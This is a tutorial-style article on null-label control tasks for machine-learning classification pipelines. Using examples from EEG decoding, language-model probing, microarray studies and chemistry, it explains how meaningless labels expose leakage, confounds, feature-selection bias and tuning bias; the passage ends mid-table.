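# Null-label control tasks: testing a classification pipeline with meaningless classes

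## What a null-label control tests

A null-label control checks a classification pipeline, the chain of steps from raw data to a reported accuracy. Researchers replace the real classes with meaningless ones, rerun the pipeline and see whether it still predicts them better than chance. If it does, its accuracy comes from something other than the structure they set out to detect. Researchers use these controls in brain decoding (predicting from a recording of brain signals what a person saw or did), in studies of neural networks' internal activity, and in medical and biological machine learning.

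In one brain-research data set, ten people looked at 72 pictures while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brains' electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The pictures fall into six ordinary categories, such as human faces, animal bodies, and fruit and vegetables, with twelve pictures in each. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, regrouped the pictures into twelve arbitrary sets of six, each containing one picture from every category. They then trained classifiers, programs that assign an item to one of a fixed list of classes, to predict from a stretch of EEG which set the viewer's picture belonged to.

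Classifiers should not be able to identify a picture's set better than chance. The sets exist only in a list that the researchers drew up years after the recordings, and the pictures in a set are no more alike than pictures chosen at random. Random guessing among twelve equal sets is right 8.3% of the time, yet one classifier reached 19.5%, and nearly all the others reliably beat chance.

Taken at face value, that result is evidence that viewers' brains respond to a grouping nobody had yet invented. Kilgallen and colleagues point out that if the same method were used to predict the astrological signs of people in photographs, an above-chance score would look like proof that viewers can sense star signs. Each viewer saw each picture 72 times, and the classifiers scored well because responses to the same picture appeared in both the training data and the test data. A classifier could learn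 the typical response to picture 31 and that picture 31 belongs to set 4, without learning anything the pictures in set 4 have in common. On responses to pictures absent from training, the same classifiers' accuracy fell to between 8% and 9%. Other groups had tested their classifiers of real categories, including faces and fruit, in the same way, so some of their accuracy may also have come from recognising individual pictures.

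### The vocabulary

In the example, the *classes* are the twelve sets, and a recording's *label* is the class the researchers gave it. The *pipeline* includes much more than the classifier. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) include rules for discarding noisy stretches of signal, normalisation, the selection of features (the individual measurements the classifier works from), tuning and the setting of thresholds. A fixed conversion of units is harmless anywhere in the pipeline because it uses no information from the sample, but an average computed over the whole sample may not be harmless.

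Researchers fit the classifier to *training data* and score it on *test data*, also called held-out data, which should not be used to fit the model or to choose between versions of it. *Accuracy* is the share of test items for which the predicted class matches the label. When data are scarce, researchers often use *cross-validation*. They split the data into several parts, train on all but one, score on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been the test data once. The reported accuracy is usually the average over these rounds.

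Held-out data protect against *overfitting*, in which a flexible classifier learns details of its training items that do not carry over to new ones. Its accuracy on the training items is then little evidence of how well it will do on new ones. But held-out data protect against this only if the test items are new in the respect that matters, which depends on their *groups*. A group is a set of examples with a common origin, such as one picture, one person, one word or one recording. Baygin and colleagues count 600 stretches of EEG from 30 people as 30 independent units if the claim concerns people outside the data.

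*Leakage* means that information about the test items or their labels reaches the model, or influences the choice of model, by a route that would not exist in real use. *Learning Exemplar Representations in Single-Trial EEG Category Decoding* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2024) gives the analogy of a student who collects several photographs of each of their friends' cats and dogs, then splits them so that photographs of the same animal end up in both the training and test sets. The student's program may learn to recognize one particular dog without learning what dogs look like in general, and still score well on the test photographs of that dog.

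Feature selection can also inflate accuracy, in a way that is harder to notice. Baygin and colleagues construct an example with 60 items, random labels and 10,000 measurements of pure noise. Among so many measurements, a few will match the labels by chance. If the researcher selects those few using all 60 items and only then cross-validates, accuracy is 93.3%. If the researcher makes a new selection in each round using only that round's training data, accuracy is 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

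A *confound* is a variable linked to the label that lets a classifier score well without detecting the property of interest. If most of the sick patients in a collection of X-rays come from one hospital, a classifier can score well by recognizing the marks of that hospital's equipment instead of the disease. Confounding and leakage overlap in practice. For example, Kilgallen and colleagues described the repeated pictures as leakage in 2024 and as a confound in 2025, and both descriptions are accurate.

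### The argument

The *chance level* is the accuracy to expect when the input carries no usable information about the label. Suppose a share p_k of the test items belongs to class k, and the classifier assigns a share q_k of the items to that class. If predictions and labels are statistically independent, the expected accuracy is the sum of q_k × p_k over all classes. With K classes of equal size, every p_k is 1/K and the q_k add up to 1, so the expected accuracy is 1/K however the classifier distributes its predictions. This gives 8.3% for twelve classes and 50% for two. With unequal classes, the chance level depends on how the predictions are distributed. If 90% of the items belong to one class, a classifier that always predicts that class scores 90% without using the input.

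Null labels are designed to have no link to any real property of the items. If they have none, if nothing in the training data bears on the labels of the particular test items, and if the researchers have calculated the chance level correctly, held-out accuracy should be at chance, apart from sampling noise. Accuracy that is reliably above chance therefore means that at least one of these assumptions is false. It does not identify which one, but researchers make the labels themselves and can usually vouch for them, so they tend to suspect the evaluation.

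Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Scores*, call this kind of reasoning a proof by contradiction. They intend it for biomedical studies in which thousands or millions of images come from a few dozen patients, mice or bacterial strains. In their simplest demonstration, they labelled handwritten digits 0 to 4 "treated" and 5 to 9 "untreated", added no mark to distinguish the two groups, and trained a small network to tell them apart. The network was about 99% accurate. They then retrained it with every other labelling of the digits that the design allowed. More than nine in ten of the labellings gave an accuracy at least as high.

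The network did put 99% of the images on the right side, but that doesn't show that the "treated" digits share something the others lack. The network can reach that accuracy just by recognising the ten shapes and storing a side for each.

The assumptions can also fail in the opposite direction. In *The Same Analysis Approach*, Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) construct an experiment with no true effect and an accuracy of 0%. Conditions A and B each occur once in each of four runs. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two, and the measurement depends only on the order: 10 for the first trial and 20 for the second. When a run in which A came first is left out for testing, A came second in two of the three remaining runs. A therefore averages 16.7 in those runs and B 13.3, so the classifier learns to label high values as A. In the run left out, A measures 10 and B measures 20, so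 both predictions are wrong. Both are also wrong when any other run is left out.

The balanced design causes this problem. A surplus in the training runs implies the opposite surplus in the test run, so the training data predict the test labels in reverse. An ordinary t-test compares the averages of the two conditions and shows no difference, because A and B each have two 10s and two 20s. Görgen and colleagues conclude that a control has to go through the same analysis as the real data, or it can miss the fault it is meant to detect.

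### Three questions and the numbers that answer them

Researchers use meaningless labels to find out whether an evaluation is clean, how much a model can memorise, and whether a score on real labels could have arisen by chance. Each question requires a different measurement, and it is easy to use the wrong one.

A null-label control tests whether an evaluation is clean by measuring held-out accuracy after retraining on null labels. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who want to reuse published models, recommends checking for leakage by shuffling the training labels and retraining, after which performance should fall to the random baseline. A score well above the baseline may indicate leakage or an error in the training or scoring procedure. Baygin and colleagues recommend a similar check, though they regard none of their diagnostics as conclusive on its own.

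A perfect training score on null labels shows that the model has enough capacity to memorise the labels, not that the evaluation is faulty. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on random labels for CIFAR10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. One network fitted the random labels of its training images perfectly but scored 9.78% on the test images, where chance is 10%. The brain-imaging network in *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* (2026) behaved similarly when people's mental-rotation scores were shuffled. Its error on the training scans kept falling while its performance on the test scans went to chance.

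Memorisation can raise scores on held-out data too, if the same items recur there. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used this to test probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as part of speech from a network's internal activity. They gave every word type a fixed random tag, so that a probe could do well only by memorising each word's tag. A high held-out score therefore measured how well the probe could memorise, whereas in the EEG example it was a fault, because the EEG classifiers were supposed to work for new pictures, while new text always contains familiar words. This kind of memorisation requires the labels to stay fixed. In a check in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), accuracy stayed at chance when the random labels changed on every pass through the training data.

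A single null run cannot show whether a score on real labels was luck. Researchers need to relabel the data many times and see how often meaningless labels score as well. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) reports an accuracy of 22.6% on 1,000 test items for decoding digits from brain recordings. The researchers shuffled the test labels 100,000 times and no shuffle matched that figure, which makes luck a very poor explanation. The result is not evidence against leakage, because they held the classifier's predictions fixed and shuffled only the answers used to score them, so a classifier that reached 22.6% through leaked information would also have passed.

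Retraining on each shuffle makes the test more thorough, but comparing real and shuffled labels still has this limit. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents an R package, includes such a comparison and treats a positive gap as suggesting signal beyond chance. The package uses its other checks to assess whether leakage has inflated that signal.

### From shuffled data to invented classes

The idea is older than machine learning. In 1935 the statistician R. A. Fisher described a test of whether a lady could tell by taste if the milk or the tea had been poured first. She would taste eight cups, four of each kind, in random order, and would have one chance in 70 of picking the right four by guessing. A year later he imagined measuring 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen and comparing the difference in average height with the differences that appear after shuffling the 200 measurements between the groups.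 Statisticians often call the tea experiment the first permutation test. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, object that its logic rests on the experimenter having randomised the cups, while the comparison of heights rests on random sampling from two populations. They add that it would not be straightforward to say which permutation test was actually the first.

Golland and Fischl (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, applied label shuffling to classifiers of medical images. Their classifier was 71% accurate at distinguishing brain scans of people with Alzheimer-type dementia from those of healthy people. To test whether a small data set could have produced this accuracy by chance, they shuffled the labels 10,000 times and repeated the training and testing each time. They described the test as a weaker guarantee than a bound on future accuracy,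 because it uses only the scans at hand. Label shuffling was already used extensively in computational biology when Ojala and Garriga (2010) studied its properties in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*. They added a test that shuffles features within each class to find out whether a classifier exploits the dependence between features.

Shuffling labels one example at a time can miss a flaw, however. If Kilgallen and colleagues had assigned labels recording by recording, two responses to the same picture would mostly have had different labels. Recognising the picture would not have helped the classifier, and accuracy would have stayed near chance with the flaw still in place. Researchers therefore assign meaningless labels to whole groups of examples. Hewitt and Liang gave each word type one random tag, Kilgallen and colleagues put each picture in one arbitrary set, and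 Wadduwage and colleagues gave all images from the same patient or strain one shuffled label.

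## Constructing the meaningless labels

To build a null-label control, researchers must decide whether to randomly label individual recordings, pictures, people or stretches of time. This choice matters most because it determines which faults the control can detect.

Let g(i) be the group that example i belongs to. A random map C assigns each group one of K labels, so example i has the null label C(g(i)). In the experiment with 72 pictures, example i is one stretch of EEG, g(i) is the picture on the screen, and C(g(i)) is the arbitrary set containing that picture. The letter C comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, where C(v) is the random behaviour of word type v.

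C assigns labels using only the identity of each group, so an input x can help to predict the null label only by revealing its group. If P(g | x) is the probability that x came from group g, then the probability that x has label k is the sum of P(g | x) over all the groups that C maps to k. *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives a version of this formula for EEG in which the group is an unbroken stretch of recording. A classifier can predict null labels this way without a list of the groups, as long as inputs from the same group resemble each other and the group appears in both the training and the test data.

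The choice of groups also limits what a control can detect. If every person sees every picture equally often, labels assigned by picture cannot show that a classifier recognises people, because knowing the person does not help it guess the label.

### Five ways to assign null labels

The simplest method assigns a random label to each example separately, so that g(i) = i. Researchers can draw each label independently, or shuffle the existing labels to keep the class sizes fixed. Recognising a picture or a person does not help the classifier predict these labels, so accuracy above chance suggests a fault involving the labels themselves, such as feature selection that uses the test items' labels, or an error in the scoring.

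*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017) describes a limitation of label shuffling for medical data with many recordings per person. Shuffling diagnoses recording by recording breaks both the link between the recordings and the disease and the link between the diagnoses and the people. If the classifier scores better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, it may be recognising the disease, the people or both.

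The alternative is to give each picture, word or person a fixed label. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, shuffled diagnoses among people with and without Parkinson's disease and gave all of a person's recordings the same new diagnosis. A classifier could no longer learn anything about Parkinson's from these labels, but it could still learn to recognize each person's recordings and match them to that person's label. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* applies the same scheme to recordings of children's movements.

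It is worth assigning meaningless labels by person, because a classifier that recognises individuals may predict their diagnoses without learning anything about the illness. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* trained a classifier only to recognise individuals from their EEG. Looking up the diagnosis of each person the classifier named separated depressed from healthy participants perfectly.

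For text, each distinct word gets one fixed random tag, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks and, more recently, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixed tags remove ambiguity. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the null task it always has the same tag, so the task is less like language than it appears.

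Giving every trial in a stretch of time the same arbitrary label tests whether a pipeline can classify recordings by when they were made. Brain recordings drift, so two moments a few seconds apart resemble each other more than two moments an hour apart, whatever the person is looking at. Li, Johansen and colleagues (2021), in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, used recordings in which pictures of different classes had appeared in random order. When they replaced the real labels with arbitrary ones that depended on the block of the session and not on the picture, accuracy rose from chance to far above it.

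The random order keeps the block labels from also labelling the picture classes. If each class had filled its own block, a high score could have come from either the block or the class. Random order also helps in the 72-picture data set, where the labels mark arbitrary sets of pictures instead of blocks. Each of the six blocks showed every picture twelve times, so the sets were spread evenly over the session and a classifier could not use slow drift to tell them apart.

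When researchers already know that a variable predicts the label, they can test whether the classifier uses anything else. They sort the examples into strata, subsets that share a value of that variable, and shuffle the real labels only within each stratum. The null label of example i is then the real label of another example in the same stratum, so this method does not fit the form C(g(i)).

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, use a shuffle of this kind alongside a fixed-label control. They copied internal states of a language model from a run where it reasoned step by step into a run where it had to answer immediately. They labelled each state by whether the copy produced the right answer, and trained probes to predict that label. States from early in the reasoning produced the right answer more often than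 later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning.

One of Mehrafarin and Konstas's controls gives all the states at a given position the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels only by detecting the position. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. This keeps each position's exact success rate but randomizes which questions are labeled as successes there. A probe can beat chance on these labels only by predicting each position's success rate, which is the shortcut they were worried about. They shuffle separately within each fold (one of the parts into which cross-validation divides the data), so the success rates also stay the same in every fold.

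Strata can be very small. In *Discriminative Calibration*, Yao and Domke (2023) test software for statistical inference by training a classifier to tell true parameter values from the software's guesses. In their basic design, each simulation produces a batch containing one true value and multiple guesses. They shuffle labels only within a batch, so each batch keeps exactly one example labelled as true, and they never split a batch between training and validation data.

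Researchers have to form the strata without looking at the labels, a condition that *Restricted Block Permutation for Two-Sample Testing* (2025) states. One of its rules sorts all the measurements by size and cuts the list into equal blocks. If one stratum instead held only patients and another only healthy people, shuffling the labels within each stratum would leave every real label in place.

The most drastic method assigns class labels from an experiment to recordings that have nothing to do with it. Xu and colleagues recorded "EEG" from ten watermelons for more than an hour each, then labeled the recordings as if each watermelon had taken part in a published experiment with 40 classes of picture. They divided each recording into 40 blocks with ten-second gaps between them. Each block had its own class and contained 50 half-second samples. They did the same with EEG from ten people who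 had been listening to speech. Using watermelons rules out any brain response, while the speech recordings show whether human EEG behaves in the same way.

*The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025) copies the layout of DEAP, a data set for recognising emotions. It divides a watermelon recording into 40 one-minute trials, 30 seconds apart, and gives each a random label of 0 or 1.

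| Null labels | What they keep | What they destroy | Fault they can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh label per example | The inputs; the class sizes too, if researchers shuffle existing labels | Every link between inputs and labels, including links through a person, picture or time | Selection or tuning that uses the test labels; scoring errors |
| Fixed label per picture, word or person | The resemblance between examples from one group, and their shared label | The link between the label and the property of interest | Recognition of individual pictures, words or people |
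| Fixed label per stretch of time | The resemblance between neighbouring moments, and their shared label | The link between the label and the stimulus, if stimuli came in random order | Reliance on slow drift in the signal |
| Shuffle within strata | The class sizes in each stratum | Any link between inputs and labels inside a stratum | Reliance on the variable that defines the strata |
| Invented design over unrelated recordings | The timing and class layout of a real experiment | Any possible response to the supposed stimuli | Accuracy that comes from the layout and the data split alone |

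### A six-example demonstration

A small example shows why the first two rows of the table differ so much. Suppose a viewer sees three pictures, P, Q and R, twice each. The first response to each picture goes into the training data and the second into the test data. There are three labels, A, B and C, so chance accuracy is 33.3%.

A classifier that could only recognise pictures, but did so perfectly, would label each test response by finding the training response to the same picture and copying its label.

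| Example | Picture | Used for | Shuffled per example | Fixed per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Training | A | B |
| 2 | Q | Training | C | A |
| 3 | R | Training | B | C |
| 4 | P | Test | B | B |
| 5 | Q | Test | C | A |
| 6 | R | Test | A | C |

With the per-example shuffle, the classifier predicts A, C and B for the test responses and gets only the middle one right. It scores 33.3%, so a researcher would conclude that nothing is wrong. With the per-picture labels, it predicts B, A and C and gets all three right. The classifier, the responses and the data split are the same in both cases.

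Other shuffles would give different scores, but their average would not reveal the fault. If the labels are independent draws, a test response matches the training response to the same picture one time in three. If researchers instead shuffle two As, two Bs and two Cs, the classifier is right only 20% of the time on average, because once a training response is labeled A, only one of the other five labels is an A. This is a small version of the reversal in Görgen and colleagues' balanced experiment. The effect almost vanishes in larger data sets. For the 5,184 responses of one viewer in the 72-picture experiment, shuffled among twelve equal classes, the average would be 8.32% instead of 8.33%.

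The per-picture score reveals the fault because the same picture is on both sides of the split. Chaibub Neto and colleagues illustrate this with eight people and two recordings each. No matter how they shuffle the diagnoses among the eight people, each person has the same label in the training and test halves. The same group had also proposed a check on this explanation in 2017. They shuffle the measurements among all the recordings, so that a person's recordings no longer have anything in common, and then apply the per-person labels again. If the high score came from recognizing people, it should now disappear.

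### Balanced sets

Random labels can still reflect real structure by accident, so they aren't always meaningless. Suppose researchers randomly divided the 72 pictures into twelve sets of six. Only 1.9% of all possible six-picture sets contain one picture from each of the six categories. On average, nearly four of the twelve sets would have at least half their pictures from a single category. One set might contain three human faces, and a classifier that had learned to detect faces could predict membership in that set better than chance, even for pictures it had never seen.

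Kilgallen and colleagues prevent this by balancing the sets. In effect, they shuffle the twelve pictures in each category and deal one to each set. Each category is then equally common in all twelve sets, so knowing a picture's category doesn't help in guessing its set. Each set also has the same number of responses, 432 per viewer, so chance is 1/12, or 8.33%. The restriction still leaves about 2.5 × 10^43 ways to divide the pictures.

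In their 2024 study, Kilgallen and colleagues call a set of this kind a pseudocategory. They built a second collection from a larger data set whose test portion has 200 objects, with one picture of each. The categories were unequal in size, so they gave each of five pseudocategories the same mixture: six foods, three animals, three tools, three vehicles, two items of clothing, two pieces of sports equipment, one bird, one container, one electronic device and one musical instrument. Each pseudocategory has 23 objects, and the chance level is 20%. They dropped categories with fewer than five objects and those too similar to others, and the final sets contain only 115 of the 200 objects.

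Balancing the sets controls only for the properties that researchers choose to balance. A set with one picture from each category may still, by chance, contain mostly bright pictures or mostly large objects. Researchers can balance brightness and size as well, but each extra condition makes suitable sets harder to find, and nobody can list every property that a brain might respond to. Researchers can deal with the remaining properties by repeating the control with new sets, because an accidental resemblance in one set is unlikely to recur in the next.

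Balance can also push accuracy below chance when whole pictures are held out for testing. Suppose the only face in set 4 is a test picture. The training data for set 4 then contain no face, while most other sets still have theirs. A classifier that detects faces will wrongly assign the test picture to one of those other sets. Researchers can avoid this by holding out all the pictures of one category together, so that every set loses the same category.

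### Class sizes, number of classes and number of draws

Null labels should usually have the same class sizes as the real ones, since a classifier can gain accuracy just by favouring a common class. Hewitt and Liang give each word a random tag, drawn in proportion to the frequencies of the real tags. *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021) does the same for grammatical features, several of which can apply to one word. If a feature occurs in 4 of every 100 words in the training text, each distinct word receives it in the null task with probability 0.04.

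Matching the frequencies this way works only on average. If one word makes up 5% of a text, the tag assigned to it will cover at least 5% of the labels. People with unusually many recordings cause the same problem. Researchers therefore need to calculate the chance level from the labels they drew, not from the frequencies they were aiming for. Shuffling labels among people who each contributed the same number of recordings avoids the problem. In one of the Parkinson's data sets that Chaibub Neto and colleagues used in 2019, 20 patients and 20 healthy people each contributed 26 recordings.

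The number of classes affects how easy a fault is to detect. Suppose a classifier recognises the group of 10% of the test items and guesses on the rest. With two classes its expected accuracy is 55%, five percentage points above chance. With twelve it is 17.5%, more than nine points above chance. Sampling noise is also smaller with twelve classes. For 1,000 independent test items, the standard error at chance is about 0.9 points, compared with 1.6 for two classes. Measured in standard errors, the effect of the same fault is more than three times as large with twelve classes.

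However, a null task used to judge a score on a real task should have the same number of classes as the real task, even if more are possible, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks do. The 72 pictures would also divide into six balanced sets of twelve, with two pictures from each category. This would match the six real categories and give a chance level of 16.7%.

Each class also needs several groups. In the six-example demonstration, every label belongs to a single picture, so holding out a picture would remove its class from the training data. The 40-block layout that Xu and colleagues copied has the same defect, because each class occupies one block. Their other two layouts, one with 40 stretches of recording divided among four classes and one with eight divided between two, let them rerun the test with whole stretches held out.

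A single draw of C can correlate with the real diagnosis by chance, especially when there are few groups. With four patients and four healthy people, there are 70 ways to assign four "patient" labels. One is the real diagnosis, and one is its exact reverse, which a classifier can learn just as well. Another 32 agree with the real diagnosis, or with its reverse, for six of the eight people. The remaining 36 divide both the patients and the healthy people evenly between the two labels. Collecting thousands of recordings from these eight people would not change these numbers, because all of a person's recordings get the same label.

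Using only the 36 balanced labellings is reasonable for testing whether the pipeline can predict a meaningless class, but it causes a problem for computing a p-value, the share of labellings that score at least as well as the real one. The usual justification for the p-value treats the real labelling as interchangeable with the others, and the real labelling is not among the 36. In *Monte Carlo testing*, Barber and Ramdas (2026) study tests that compare real data with copies that are not fully interchangeable with it, including balanced permutation tests. Such tests can produce too many false alarms, but Barber and Ramdas prove that the false alarm rate is at most twice the intended one if the real data and each copy are independent draws given some hidden variable.

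Researchers should choose the unit to be labeled, the number of classes, the balancing rules and the number of random label assignments before they see any accuracy scores. Otherwise they can keep drawing new assignments until one gives the answer they want. If a sound pipeline has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each assignment, and the results are independent, twenty assignments will produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Someone defending a faulty pipeline can likewise keep drawing until it happens to score near chance. Researchers should also save the random seed so that others can recreate the labels.

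## Running the whole pipeline on the null labels

Most pipelines use the labels several times before training starts. If researchers bring in the null labels after one of these steps has already used the real labels, the control cannot test that step. The procedure is therefore:

1. List every operation between the raw data and the reported score, and mark those that use the labels. Include manual decisions, such as dropping noisy trials or trying another classifier.
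2. Replace the real labels with null labels before the earliest marked operation, and keep the real labels out of the program's reach from then on.
3. Rerun everything from that point exactly as for the real labels, including data splitting, feature selection, resampling, tuning, training and scoring. If the real analysis tried 50 settings, the null run has to try 50 too.
4. Repeat with new null labels, for a number of draws fixed in advance.
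5. Save every score, with its random seed, selected features and chosen settings.

Researchers can easily leave the data split off the list in step 1. Stratified cross-validation, a common default, uses the labels to give every fold the same mixture of classes. If researchers keep the folds they made for the real labels, the mixture of null classes will vary from fold to fold, and accuracy can fall below chance for the reason Görgen and colleagues described.

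### Why the entry point matters

Suppose a researcher has 40 examples, 20 in each class, and 5,000 features of pure noise. The researcher picks the 20 features that correlate most strongly with the labels across all 40 examples, then cross-validates a classifier that uses only those features.

The correlation between a noise feature and the labels averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√40, or 0.16. The largest of N independent normal values is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, so the strongest of the 5,000 features should correlate with the labels at about √(2 ln(5000)/40), or 0.65. This formula gives a somewhat high estimate for such a small sample, and the exact distribution gives a median of 0.57. The twentieth-strongest feature has a correlation of about 0.45.

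These correlations are computed partly from the examples that cross-validation later holds out for testing. A feature that happens to be high in class A across the 40 examples will tend to be high in the class A test examples too. A classifier that just adds up twenty such features, after reversing any that are low in class A instead, gets about 99% of held-out examples right, but it would be right only half the time on new data.

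A null-label control can expose this fault only if the researcher shuffles the labels before selecting features. If the researcher keeps the 20 features chosen with the real labels, shuffles the labels and repeats only the cross-validation, accuracy falls to about 50%, because those features don't match the shuffled labels. Accuracy is then 49 points higher on the real labels, so the pipeline looks sound. If the researcher instead selects 20 features again after shuffling, the new features match the shuffled labels, and accuracy returns to about 99%.

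If the researcher repeats the selection inside each round of cross-validation, as in Baygin and colleagues' corrected example, accuracy is about 50% for both the real and the null labels.

### Genes and molecules

Around 2000, cancer researchers began to publish many classifiers based on microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. The studies often had fewer than 100 samples. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, tested the usual method on 40 colon tumours and 22 normal tissues, with 2,000 genes measured in each. They shuffled the labels 20 times and each time trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, while discarding the least useful genes.

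Choosing the genes using all 62 samples gave a cross-validated error on these meaningless labels of close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. When Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the gene selection inside each round of cross-validation, the error was between 40% and 45%, compared with 46% for guessing in proportion to the class sizes.

The real labels did carry information, but the same fault exaggerated it. With Fisher's linear discriminant, three genes seemed to give an error of 6.5%, but the corrected estimate was about 15% even with more than seven genes. In that analysis, Ambroise and McLachlan had first used all the samples to cut the 2,000 genes to 400 to save computing time, which they acknowledged added a small bias of its own. A null run of that analysis would have to start before this cut.

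Simon, Radmacher and colleagues (2003), in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data*, warned about the same problem. They simulated data sets of 20 random profiles with 6,000 genes each, and arbitrarily put ten profiles in each class. Simon (2003), in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, summarises the results:

| What they cross-validated | Result on random profiles |
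|---|---|
| Nothing | No errors in 98.2% of data sets |
| Only the steps after gene selection | No errors in 90.2% of data sets |
| Gene selection and everything after it | Median of 11 errors out of 20 |

Even with the correct procedure, the number of errors ranged from 0 to 20 across data sets. A single null run of a sound pipeline could therefore give a perfect score, so step 4 uses several draws.

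Simon also describes a breast cancer study in which the error for patients who stayed disease-free was 27% with incomplete cross-validation and 41% with full cross-validation. The 41% appeared only in the study's online supplement.

Chemists use a similar control, called y-randomization, to check models that predict a property of a compound, such as its biological activity, from numerical summaries of its structure called descriptors. *y-Randomization and its variants in QSPR/QSAR* (Rücker and colleagues, 2007) describes it as shuffling the measured property among the compounds, then building new models from the original pool of descriptors with the same procedure. The chemist compares the real model's r², the share of variation it accounts for, with the r² of the models built on shuffled data.

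Here r² measures how well a model fits the data it was built on, so it is above zero on shuffled data even when nothing is wrong with the pipeline. For 41 compounds and four descriptors fixed in advance, the average r² on shuffled data is 4/40, or 0.10. But if the chemist chose the four from a pool of 53, there were 292,825 possible sets, and the best of them would average above 0.4 on shuffled data if the descriptors were independent. A chemist who shuffles the data but keeps the original four descriptors gets the wrong baseline of 0.10. A real model with an r² of 0.4 then looks impressive, even though it is no better than the average from repeating the full search on shuffled data.

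Real descriptors often overlap, so a pool of 53 offers fewer than 53 independent chances to find a match. Rücker and colleagues found that replacing the descriptors with random numbers gave a higher r² than shuffling the property did, and they recommend comparing the real model with both. They applied the test to several published models, and some failed.

The same rule applies when the pipeline's output isn't an accuracy. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, trained probes to detect, for example, whether a language model's internal activity reflects that a character in a story acted intentionally. They used each probe to find a direction in that activity, removed the direction's overlap with the other probes' directions, and rescaled it. They then pushed the activity along the direction to see whether the model's judgments of blame changed.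 For one of their controls, they trained a probe on shuffled labels and put it through the same procedure.

### Resampling before the split

When one class is rare, researchers often add copies of its examples to balance the classes. If they do this before splitting the data, copies of the same example can end up in both the training and test sets.

Suppose there are 80 examples of a common class and 20 of a rare one, and again every measurement is noise. The researcher makes three extra copies of each rare example, so that each class has 80, and puts a random fifth of the rows in the test set. More than 99% of the rare test examples then have an identical copy in the training set. A classifier that gives each test example the label of its closest match in the training set will get those right. It will also get about 76% of the common test examples right, because most of the distinct training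 examples belong to the common class. Its overall accuracy is about 88%, compared with 50% by chance.

If the researcher assigns the null labels before copying the examples, all four versions of an example share a label and the null run also scores about 88%. If the researcher shuffles labels among the 160 rows after copying, the control fails to detect the fault, as the per-example shuffle did with the repeated pictures.

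Some researchers use SMOTE, a method that creates new examples by blending existing ones from the rare class. The blends resemble the examples they came from, though they are not exact copies. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared the two methods on 777 data sets with unequal classes and found that both inflated scores by practically the same amount.

### Tuning on the test set

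Researchers often try several versions of a classifier and keep the best. If they choose by test accuracy, the chosen version's score is partly luck.

Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, treat the error of a classifier tested on separate data as roughly normal and centred on one half when the classes do not differ. With 100 randomly labelled test items, half in each class, the standard deviation of the accuracy is five percentage points. The highest of 50 independent normal values averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 50 independent settings averages about 61% accuracy, and the best of ten averages about 58%. With 10,000 test items, the best of 50 would average only 51%.

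A null run exposes this only if it repeats the search. A researcher who reruns only the best setting on null labels will get about 50%, because the search chose that setting for how well it matched the real test labels.

Similar classifiers make similar mistakes, so real settings are not independent, and the calculation gives too high a figure for 50 variants of one method. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured the effect with 124 variants that a statistician might try. They combined ten classification methods with different settings and ways of choosing genes, and repeated the gene selection inside each fold. They ran all 124 variants on 20 shuffles of the labels in the colon data and 20 in a prostate cancer data set. The shuffles were balanced, so none resembled the real diagnosis.

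| Median error on shuffled labels | Colon | Prostate |
|---|---|---|
| All 124 variants | 43% | 52% |
| Best variant, with the gene selection rule and number of genes fixed | 34% | 46% |
| Best of all 124 variants | 31% | 41% |

More than half of the improvement came from choosing among methods. Researchers often make that choice informally, by trying one method after another, and it is easy to leave out of the script that runs the control.

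Boulesteix and Strobl suggest that researchers without fresh validation data report the best error on the real labels beside the median best error on shuffled labels. For the colon data these errors are 11% and 31%, so the error on the real labels is still much lower than luck and searching would explain. The usual way to prevent the bias from tuning is nested cross-validation, which chooses the settings in an inner round that uses only the training data. Boulesteix and Strobl thought this approach needed more study before researchers could use it routinely to choose between whole methods. A null run of a correctly nested pipeline should score at chance.

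### Which labels to shuffle

The procedure above shuffles all the labels together. Some researchers shuffle only the training labels and score the model on the real test labels, as *PRAISE* recommends. Others shuffle only the test labels, as *MegNIST* did.

| Fault | Shuffle all labels | Shuffle training labels only | Shuffle test labels only, with predictions fixed |
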